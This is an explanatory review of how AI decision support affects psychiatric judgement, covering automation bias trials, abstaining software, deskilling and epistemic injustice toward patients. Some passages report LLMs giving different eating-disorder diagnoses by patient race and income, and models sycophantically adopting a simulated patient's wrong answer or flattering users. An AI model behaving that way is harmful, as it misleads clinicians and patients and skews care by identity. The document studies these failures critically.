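A psychiatrist who has checked a recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. She relies on the software appropriately if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The same clinician can do both, and her average results may then look as if she had never used the software.

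### Telling the errors apart

Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it leaves out, despite contrary evidence. Van Zyl (2026) explains in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that this bias produces two types of error. Clinicians make errors of commission when they follow bad advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

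Suppose a man with low mood tells his psychiatrist that two years ago he barely slept for a fortnight and spent all his savings. If she still follows the software's recommendation to prescribe an antidepressant alone, she makes an error of commission. She would instead make an error of omission if he didn't mention that fortnight and she failed to ask about mania because the software gave no warning of bipolar disorder.

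Anchoring is the tendency of people's later judgements to move towards the first answer they see, whatever its source. A diagnosis of depression in a referral letter can anchor a psychiatrist as firmly as one from a program.

To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know what the clinician would have chosen without advice and which answer is right, and they need some of the advice to be wrong. Agreement between clinician and software shows little by itself, because she may have been going to prescribe that drug anyway. If she answers both before and after seeing the advice, the informative cases look like this:

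| Her first choice | The advice | Her final choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance (error of commission) |

Errors of omission show up only when the software fails to flag a problem. To test for anchoring, researchers can vary when the advice appears. If it has less influence on clinicians who have already committed to an answer, anchoring is part of the explanation. Researchers can also give two groups the same wrong advice and tell only one group that it came from a machine. If both groups do equally badly, the clinicians are deferring to advice in general, not specifically to automation.

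### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios based on five patient descriptions. Five scenarios came without advice. For the other 12, the researchers wrote recommendations, eight right and four wrong, and presented them as coming from a machine-learning model.

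Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked. The screen listed five drugs. For a wrong recommendation, the researchers put a poor choice at the top, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and left the other four unchanged.

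| | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with advice, all cases | 0.356 |
| After right advice | 0.384 |
| After wrong advice | 0.299 |
| After wrong advice with a feature-based explanation | 0.262 |
| Simulated system alone | 0.667 |

Anyone who always picked the drug at the top of the list would have scored 0.667. The clinicians scored barely half that, because they ignored most of the good advice and the bad advice still made their choices worse. Right advice raised their accuracy by 0.027, which could be chance, while wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, which was statistically significant. As right advice was twice as common, the two effects cancelled out:

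(2/3 × 0.027) − (1/3 × 0.058) ≈ −0.001

Based on the same figures, if only one recommendation in ten were wrong and clinicians reacted as they did here, their accuracy would rise to about 0.376, although the system alone would score 0.9. Clinicians might trust a better system more, but then they would also be more likely to follow its remaining wrong recommendations.

The clinicians didn't seem to notice the effect on their choices. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without a recommendation, 3.65 after a correct one and 3.62 after a wrong one. They rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52). A clinic would probably not discover the problem by asking its staff how well the new software was working.

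Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves extremely familiar with it did so only 5% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine learning may affect willingness to use it. But choosing at random among the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and the clinicians who reported more familiarity also made less accurate choices. The researchers recruited through social media and paid with a $20 gift card, so some participants may have answered without much thought, which would have made good advice look less useful than it is.

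The experiment took place in August 2019, before clinicians could consult an LLM about a patient. Since then, researchers have studied how psychiatrists judge AI advice and whether patients do better when their clinicians have it.

### The same advice with a different label

Clinicians may reject good advice because they distrust machines. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, tested this with 83 psychiatrists and psychiatric residents in Canada. The participants read notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression and, for each visit, rated a summary of the note and a treatment recommendation. Everyone saw the same material, but half believed AI had produced it and half believed the patient's own psychiatrist had.

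When the recommendation was right, participants rated it 3.13 out of 5 if they thought it came from AI and 3.61 if they thought it came from the psychiatrist. When it was wrong, the ratings were 1.75 and 1.86, which did not differ significantly. The direct test of whether the label mattered more for right advice than for wrong advice fell short of significance (P = 0.079), so these results do not establish that psychiatrists rate AI advice lower only when it is right.

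The preference for the psychiatrist may also be sensible, because a psychiatrist who has been treating the patient knows things about her that are not in the notes. A fairer comparison would attribute the advice to a psychiatrist who had read the same notes but never met her.

Participants were much better at spotting bad recommendations than bad summaries. Their average ratings fell from 3.37 for correct recommendations to 1.80 for incorrect ones, but only from 3.60 for good summaries to 2.95 for bad ones. One of the bad summaries left out the patient's side effects and serious stresses in her life. Participants had just read the full note and could compare the summary with it, which a psychiatrist who reads only the summary before a busy clinic cannot do.

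Maslej and colleagues measured clinicians' opinions of the advice but not what they prescribed, and opinions can be a poor guide to prescribing. Clinicians in the earlier antidepressant experiment also thought less of the wrong advice, yet they chose worse drugs after seeing it.

### The AID-ME trial

The AID-ME trial, published in 2025, tested decision support on real patients with moderate or severe depression. The system predicted a patient's chance of remission on each antidepressant and combined this with a clinical algorithm for managing treatment. The trial recruited 47 clinicians at nine sites and randomised them in clusters, so all patients of the same clinician received the same type of care. Both groups received training in treatment guidelines and could use questionnaires that their patients filled in, but only one group had the system.

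Among the 61 patients analyzed, 12 of 42 (28.6%) reached remission with the system, compared with none of 19 without it (P = 0.012). Patients in the system group also improved faster, and the system caused none of the three serious adverse events.

A trial this small can show that an effect probably exists, but not how large it is. The usual calculation gives a plausible remission rate of about 16% to 45% with the system and 0% to 18% without it. If two of the 19 patients in the comparison group had recovered, the difference would no longer have been significant. None did, which is surprising because about 30% of patients in the large study from the early 2000s recovered on their first treatment. Patients who share a clinician also tend to have similar results, so 61 patients grouped by clinician provide less information than 61 independent ones.

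The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, which should also record what clinicians did with the advice. The remission rates can't show whether the predictions led to better drug choices, or whether the algorithm helped by prompting clinicians to raise a dose or change a failing treatment sooner.

### Wrong advice in other specialties

Researchers in other areas of medicine have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to see how they respond. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one such experiment, in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

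| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores used for comparison. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

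Radiologists can also miss what the software misses. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers tested few readers and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. A summary with gaps could cause similar errors of omission.

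LLMs can mislead doctors in the same way. In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and half were offered advice with serious errors planted in three cases. Doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The course didn't make the doctors immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

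Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice when it comes from an LLM. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 US doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked on difficult cases. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its advice would have improved most doctors' answers if they had known how to obtain it and when to accept it. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting that training and a more collaborative way of working may increase the benefit.

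Some of this over-reliance may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Maslej and colleagues report that in an experiment of the same design, almost a third of radiologists followed the wrong advice every time, regardless of which source they thought it came from. If so, replacing the software with advice from a confident colleague would leave much of the problem in place.

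### Doctors' notes in the PreA trial

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of AI advice in ordinary practice. Their trial, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone beforehand and 4.4 minutes when they hadn't used it.

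The researchers trained a program to distinguish specialists' notes written after a PreA report from notes written without one, to test whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The program did no better than chance (an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect; P = 0.81). The two sets of notes also didn't differ significantly in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content.

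That conclusion is too strong. The specialists read the reports on the patients' phones, which the researchers chose to prevent copying, so the result may not apply to a report displayed in the record beside an empty note. At least about a quarter of the specialists' notes were also blank for each of the three parts that the researchers compared with PreA's reports (history, diagnosis and tests). Most importantly, a specialist could occasionally follow a wrong suggestion without changing the general character of the notes. Detecting this would require knowing which reports were wrong and what the specialist would have decided without them.

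The specialists' answers suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among the features they valued most. The trial excluded people with psychological disorders, so it offers no direct evidence about psychiatric patients.

### What carries over to psychiatry

The tendency to follow wrong advice very probably carries over to psychiatric practice, since most of the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were psychiatrists. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because it depends on how often the advice is wrong, how hard the case is and how easily the clinician can check the advice.

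Psychiatrists find it harder than radiologists to learn when to distrust a tool. A radiologist eventually learns from a biopsy whether a shadow was cancer. If a patient doesn't recover on the recommended antidepressant, the psychiatrist learns little about the tool, because most patients don't recover on their first drug, whoever chooses it. The predictions are also weak. A model that *Blocking the Reflection* describes as promising predicts response to ten antidepressants with an AUC of 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Advice based on such a model will often turn out badly even when the software works as intended, so a psychiatrist can't judge from a few bad outcomes whether to stop using it.

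These experiments used written cases, whereas a psychiatrist can talk to the patient. The man with low mood can tell her that he has taken the recommended drug before and didn't sleep for a week. This protects him only if she asks and takes the answer seriously.

Errors of omission are a particular worry with suicide-risk scores. The models in Spittal and colleagues' review missed more than half of the patients who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, yet most discussion of pop-up alerts concerns patients whom the software flags. If staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, they may ask unflagged patients fewer questions than they did before the clinic had the software. A trial could check this by counting how often staff ask unflagged patients about suicidal thoughts, with and without the system.

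### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before the software shows its own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing strategy because it makes people think through a case when they might otherwise accept the answer they are given. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such strategies on members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice with these strategies than when the advice was simply explained, but they liked the most effective designs least.

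Forcing people to decide first can also make them less willing to change their minds. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This is consistent with the radiologists anchoring on their own first answers. The strategy is therefore better suited to tools whose mistakes would do more harm if followed than their correct advice would do good, and less suited to highly accurate tools.

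Maslej and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had studied how these strategies would affect psychiatric decisions. The strategies would at least give the psychiatrist time to ask what the patient wants before seeing which drug the system recommends.

Requiring clinicians to click again to confirm a decision can make them more likely to accept an AI's suggestion. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists using a diagnostic dashboard for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23%. No real psychologists took part, and some of the rise came from the simulation's own rules, which turned weakly supported overrides into acceptances. The risk is still realistic, because busy clinicians may choose whichever option takes fewer clicks. A clinic that wants independent judgement should ensure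 that disagreeing with the AI takes no more effort than agreeing.

### Software that abstains

Developers can also program a system to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, as the guardrail in Correll's depression tool does. Simulations of this approach usually assume that clinicians who receive no advice decide as they would have without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians treated patients who had severe breathing problems caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The figures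 below cover only the conditions where the system's predictions were liable to mislead.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians stopped giving the unnecessary treatment but still missed treatment that patients needed. They seem to have taken the lack of a pneumonia result as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the causes the AI did display came to mind more easily and made clinicians less likely to think of others.

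The experiment tested abstention under unusually favorable conditions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong. Clinicians who had used decision support before did recover their full accuracy when the AI abstained, but they also differed from the others in age and profession, so their experience may not be the reason.

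Psychiatric software that abstains could cause the same problem. If a program lists depression and anxiety as likely but abstains on bipolar disorder, the psychiatrist may fail to consider bipolar disorder herself. When information is missing, Correll's tool produces a list of questions to ask. A list of questions about past mania seems safer than no output on bipolar disorder, because it shows the psychiatrist what she still has to find out.

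### Explanations and warnings

Many developers hope that clinicians will catch mistakes if the software explains its advice. The antidepressant experiment tested this with three types of explanation. A feature-based explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. A heuristic-based one gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. A placebo explanation consisted only of a statement that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

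After wrong advice, clinicians' accuracy was 0.262 with the feature-based explanation, 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo and 0.327 with the prescribing rules. All four scores were below the 0.357 that clinicians achieved without advice, but only the feature-based score was significantly lower. The four scores overlap too much to prove that the feature-based explanation is worse than none. *From model failure to system harm* cites a similar result from a randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

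A list of features shows what went into a prediction, but the features behind a bad recommendation can look sensible, so the list may not give the psychiatrist a reason to doubt it. A rule such as "Avoid venlafaxine in patients with this heart condition" would give her one, and she could check it in a formulary. Prescribing rules did best in the experiment, though the difference could be due to chance.

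A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on three LLMs from different families rating the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for their reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

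The trial tested the two cues together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light is also automated advice, and doctors may over-rely on it too. It should work well on planted errors, which other models can recognise. It would work less well on a mistake that all the models share, such as one learned from the same psychiatric literature, and a green light would then make the bad advice more convincing.

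Sliders like those Kleinerman and colleagues tested might also make doctors think about a ranking before accepting it, but their experiment could not measure over-reliance.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who uses software every day may get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, and it was on colonoscopy. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun to use AI that highlights possible polyps during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

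The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. However, the study wasn't randomised, so the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. The association remained after adjusting for recorded differences, but the adjustment can't account for unrecorded ones. The study also doesn't show that the doctors had lost a skill. They may have been less watchful on the days without AI, which a reminder might fix, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

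van Zyl argues that psychologists face the same danger, but has to draw on other fields to make the case. One example is an experiment in which people who wrote essays with an LLM showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote unaided, and did worse when they lost access to it. van Zyl takes this to show lasting changes in the capacity to think. It may show only that the brain does less work when the task is easier, and writing an essay is in any case a long way from interviewing a patient.

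The worry about trainees is more convincing. An experienced psychiatrist who leaves the first interview to an intake assistant has already conducted thousands, but a resident who starts from the assistant's summary may never learn to notice, for example, that a patient changes the subject whenever his father comes up. Van Zyl describes this as failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one, and a before-and-after study of experienced clinicians would not detect it.

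Psychiatry also lacks a routine measure like the adenoma detection rate, so a decline could go unnoticed for years. A service could check for one by asking clinicians to rate filmed interviews without assistance, as Lenz and colleagues did, before it introduces the software and every year afterwards. Comparing their ratings with those of clinicians at services without the software would help separate its effect from other changes. Residents could also conduct a set number of first interviews themselves and write down their diagnosis before opening the software's report, so that their supervisors can assess it.

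## How AI affects whether patients are believed and what they decide

A resident who interviews a patient before opening the software's report has only the patient's account to go on. If she opens the report first, she may believe the patient less when the patient's account disagrees with it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this general kind of wrong epistemic injustice. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* quotes her definition of it as a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower".

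### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

Fricker described two forms of epistemic injustice in her 2007 book of that name. Testimonial injustice means giving a person's word less credence than it deserves because of prejudice about who they are. For example, a doctor who thinks women exaggerate pain may doubt a woman when he would have believed a man. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had little say in shaping shared concepts. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, many women with the condition could only understand it as failing at motherhood. An existing concept that fits badly can do similar harm. For example, a widow may find comfort in hearing her husband's voice, while her medical notes record only an auditory hallucination.

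Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that psychiatric patients are more exposed to epistemic injustice than people with physical illnesses. Many people assume that someone with a mental illness is irrational, and doctors learn to trust hard evidence, such as test results, more than what patients tell them. Psychiatric patients seldom have such evidence to support what they say. They have also had little part in writing the diagnostic categories that clinicians apply to them.

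### When doubt is justified

A psychiatrist can doubt a patient without wronging them. *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* (Kious, Lewis and Kim, 2023) describes a depressed man in an emergency department who denies any recent suicide attempt. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of paracetamol, and he has abrasions all the way round his neck. Kious, Lewis and Kim would doubt his denial and look for another explanation of the marks.

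They also point out that a diagnosis, unlike race or gender, sometimes does affect how reliable a person's account is. This is right, but a diagnosis casts doubt only on particular claims. Mania can distort a man's view of his business prospects, but it is no reason to doubt him when he says that lithium makes his hands shake. A clinician who doubts a patient because of a diagnosis should be able to name the claim that the diagnosis makes doubtful and then try to check that claim, for instance by calling a relative.

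The two sides disagree about how often psychiatrists get this wrong. Kious and colleagues argue that the critics generalise from a few cases that ordinary standards of good practice already condemn. Ian Kidd and colleagues replied on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2023) that patients still report not being listened to, despite those standards. Neither argument settles the matter, because clinicians may not meet the standards, and a patient may feel unheard by a doctor who had good reason to doubt them. Research on patients' experience is also limited. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, a plan for a review published in October 2026, found no earlier review of how people with psychosis experience epistemic injustice.

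### Machine-credentialed disbelief

McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, worry that clinicians will give an AI output more weight than their own judgement or the patient's account because the output looks objective. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, use the term "machine-credentialed disbelief" for when a clinician sets aside what a patient says because it conflicts with a model's score or category. They accept that this kind of disbelief existed before AI, but think AI may spread it by backing it with a number and repeating it across a whole service. Fear of blame also pushes clinicians to follow a validated tool, since they may have to justify departing from it later.

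The most detailed real example comes from pain medicine. US states keep databases of opioid prescriptions, and a product called NarxCare uses such records to score each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi (2023) reports in *Automated opioid risk scores* that NarxCare's maker does not disclose how it calculates the scores. The factors reportedly include how many doctors a patient has seen, how far they travel, how they pay and whether they have a history of sexual abuse. Someone with a complicated illness in a rural area could therefore score highly without ever misusing a drug.

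Kathryn took opioids for severe pain from endometriosis. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist stopped treating her, because of a high score she hadn't known about. She later worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had raised it, but she couldn't get her record corrected. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), Pozzi argues that doctors had used the score as a "marker of trustworthiness".

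This was less clearly testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which requires prejudice. If the doctors trusted a score that was wrong only because of the pets, they made a mistake based on bad data. It would be testimonial injustice if they dismissed her protests as the sort of thing an addict says. Prejudice can also enter through the score, if it treats a history of abuse as evidence that a patient is dishonest. Better data would correct the mistake about the pets but not the doctors' prejudice.

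Pozzi also sees hermeneutical injustice here, because the company's hidden formula in effect defines "high risk of misuse", and neither doctors nor patients can revise that definition. The concept fits cases where doctors never mention the score better than it fits Kathryn's, since she came to understand what had happened and could explain it. In interviews that Pozzi cites, one clinician described keeping the database report secret from patients as far as possible, and another described fetching it to confront patients who seemed to be lying. But those interviews date from 2014 and 2016 and were about prescription databases in general, so they are weak evidence about algorithmic scores. The company says that nobody should deny patients medication on the basis of its information alone.

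### Rising suicidal thoughts and a low score

McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department for help with very distressing suicidal thoughts. A model rates the patient's need as low, partly because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient back to outpatient care. Suppose the patient is a woman who says the suicidal thoughts have been getting worse all week.

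If the model used only her record, its score is a starting estimate and her account is new evidence. Suppose it put her chance of attempting suicide in the next month at 0.5%, and that people who go on to make an attempt are ten times as likely as others to describe thoughts like hers. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives:

(0.005 / 0.995) × 10 ≈ 0.05

These odds correspond to a probability of about 4.8%, nearly ten times the original estimate. The numbers are invented, but they show that an accurate score may be no reason to doubt her. In the Vanderbilt comparison, patients' answers to a few questions predicted suicide attempts better than the model did.

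If the model's output already reflects the patient's answers, the psychiatrist can't count them a second time, but should ask why they made so little difference. In the imagined case, the model gives less weight to the patient's reasons because of her diagnosis. She has said that this week is different, and an old diagnosis can't show that she is wrong, even if a new report of suicidal thoughts gives less information when she has reported them for years. McCradden and colleagues add that a patient in this position may start to doubt her own reliability and feel unable to dispute the assessment.

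Another of their cases shows the opposite conflict. A patient who has spent the day watching the news posts a link with a joke about jumping off the balcony. An app alerts the psychiatrist, who applies for a compulsory evaluation even though the patient denies being suicidal. The post was a good reason to get in touch. But the patient's explanation accounts for it completely, whereas the man in the emergency department had no explanation for the paracetamol in his blood. To override the patient's denial, the psychiatrist would need evidence that can't be explained as a joke.

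*First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) raises the same problem for software that infers mental states from phone and sensor data. It cites a study of 63 people with schizophrenia in which such data predicted relapse with 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity, so false alarms would be common. The software can mistake a phone left on a table, or inactivity caused by a broken leg, for a sign of relapse. The patient can easily explain the mistake if the clinician listens. But psychiatrists often take disagreement as part of the illness, and if both agreeing and disagreeing with the software count as signs of relapse, nothing the patient says can correct it.

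### Whether consistent scoring could reduce prejudice

McCradden and colleagues concede that AI might also make psychiatry fairer. Race and ethnicity can bias psychiatrists' diagnoses, and a program that applies the same rule to everyone could reduce the differences between clinicians. For example, a doctor who suspects a young Black man of exaggerating might question him more carefully if a tool rated his risk as high.

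Pozzi replies that colleagues can notice one prejudiced doctor and correct the problem, while a biased system affects every patient it scores and no single doctor can change it. This is true, but a developer who finds such a bias can correct it in every clinic at once, while nobody can correct a thousand doctors at once. This benefit depends on someone testing the system for bias in each patient group, which is harder for outsiders when a company keeps its formula secret. Treating all patients by the same method is also not enough, since the Ontario model for predicting incidents on psychiatric wards did so and still identified a much smaller share of incidents among Black patients.

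LLMs may not give consistent answers. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases, varying the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Half the cases described textbook anorexia, and the rest were ambiguous, with signs such as weight loss, poor appetite and social withdrawal that could also suggest depression. Ten LLMs from five developers each had to give a single diagnosis for every case.

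In the textbook cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latine patients. They also diagnosed it less often in low-income patients (20%) than in high-income patients (27%).

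Based on the percentages, Black patients were two and a half times as likely as White patients to be diagnosed with depression. The paper describes them as over six times more likely, but that figure is an adjusted odds ratio.

The results by gender are odd and need checking. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman in any of 720 answers, but they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Among men, Black patients had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White patients, so the overall excess among Black patients came entirely from women. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair of cases, but the pattern could also have arisen if the wording varied between the larger groups. They have published the cases, so other researchers can check whether it did.

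If the result holds, it shows that a patient's identity changed the models' diagnoses. It doesn't show which diagnoses were wrong, because the ambiguous cases had no correct one. Requiring a single diagnosis may also have exaggerated the differences. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which are now old, and no clinicians diagnosed the same cases. Still, if an intake summary suggests depression in a Latino man who has been starving himself, his psychiatrist might never ask about his eating.

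### Patients who consult a chatbot first

Patients also bring AI into the consultation themselves. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this. In a 2026 survey of 1,200 psychologists, 77% had treated patients who used AI for mental health support, and 30% said patients had used it to diagnose themselves. Many patients apparently don't tell anyone. In a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. Chatbot users were also more likely than others to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so some probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and didn't.

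A psychiatrist who doesn't know about the chatbot may mistake its diagnosis for independent support of what the patient thinks. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested how far a patient's own theory can steer an LLM. It used 1,273 questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset, each with four possible answers. Another LLM played the patient and talked to the model under test for three rounds before that model chose an answer. The simulated patient either described the case neutrally or favoured a wrong answer throughout, emphasising whatever supported it without leaving out the contrary facts.

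| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a patient who favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini (a reasoning model) | 87.2% | 85.1% |

When GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong, it chose the patient's preferred answer 81% of the time. The lowest share among the six standard models was 47%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected by chance, but they had picked the most plausible wrong answer for the patient to favour, so the models would probably have chosen it in more than a third of their errors anyway. The questions covered general medicine, and real patients are rarely so insistent. Newer models may resist patients' suggestions at least as well as o1-mini did.

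The model o1-mini scored 85% when it questioned the insistent patient itself, but 64% to 76% when it judged conversations that the other models had conducted with that patient. A psychiatrist who reads a patient's chatbot transcript may have the same difficulty, because the chatbot has already chosen which questions to ask. She would do better to take the history again. Kahlon and colleagues advise clinicians to ask what the patient typed as well as what the chatbot concluded, because the prompt often contains the diagnosis.

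### When a chatbot strengthens a patient's position

A chatbot can help with a hermeneutical problem by giving patients a word for what they are experiencing. Suppose a man on an antipsychotic can't sit still, and the ward staff write that he is agitated. He describes the feeling to a chatbot, which suggests akathisia, a restlessness these drugs can cause. He can then ask whether his dose is too high, and his psychiatrist can examine him for akathisia. The suggestion helps him even if it is wrong, because it gives them something specific to check.

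Consulting a chatbot can also limit a patient's choices if it convinces them of a diagnosis before the appointment. If a chatbot tells a woman that she has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), she may describe only the symptoms that fit, ask for a stimulant and leave out the month in which she hardly slept. She then has a firm preference but a poorer understanding of her options, and autonomy depends partly on that understanding. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* points out that a chatbot's ready-made categories can also fit a person's experience badly. The clinician may make things worse by dismissing everything she says as something she got from ChatGPT, including the parts that are true.

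Very little research examines what psychiatric patients do after an AI system suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Kahlon and colleagues found scarce evidence on whether patients keep taking their medication and few studies of the effect on their relationship with the psychiatrist. In the survey of young people, 92% of users called the advice helpful, though this may partly be because chatbots tend to flatter people. One case report describes a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who asked ChatGPT about home safety. He came to read its routine answers as personal warnings, stopped his antipsychotic and relapsed. A single case can't show that the chatbot caused this. Results from the PETRUSHKA trial in depression are more encouraging. Patients stayed on their antidepressants longer when software had ranked the options, but a clinician also went through the ranking with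 them.

### Epistemic humility in a consultation

McCradden and colleagues recommend epistemic humility, which means treating one's conclusions as provisional and weighing scientific evidence, professional judgement and the patient's experience together. It applies to the psychiatrist's own opinion as much as to the software's output. It requires her to seek out the patient's account but not to believe everything she hears, so it is compatible with the scepticism that Kious and colleagues defend. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* quotes the philosopher Anna Drożdżowicz, who describes a duty to "attend to and/or solicit" patients' reports of their own experience.

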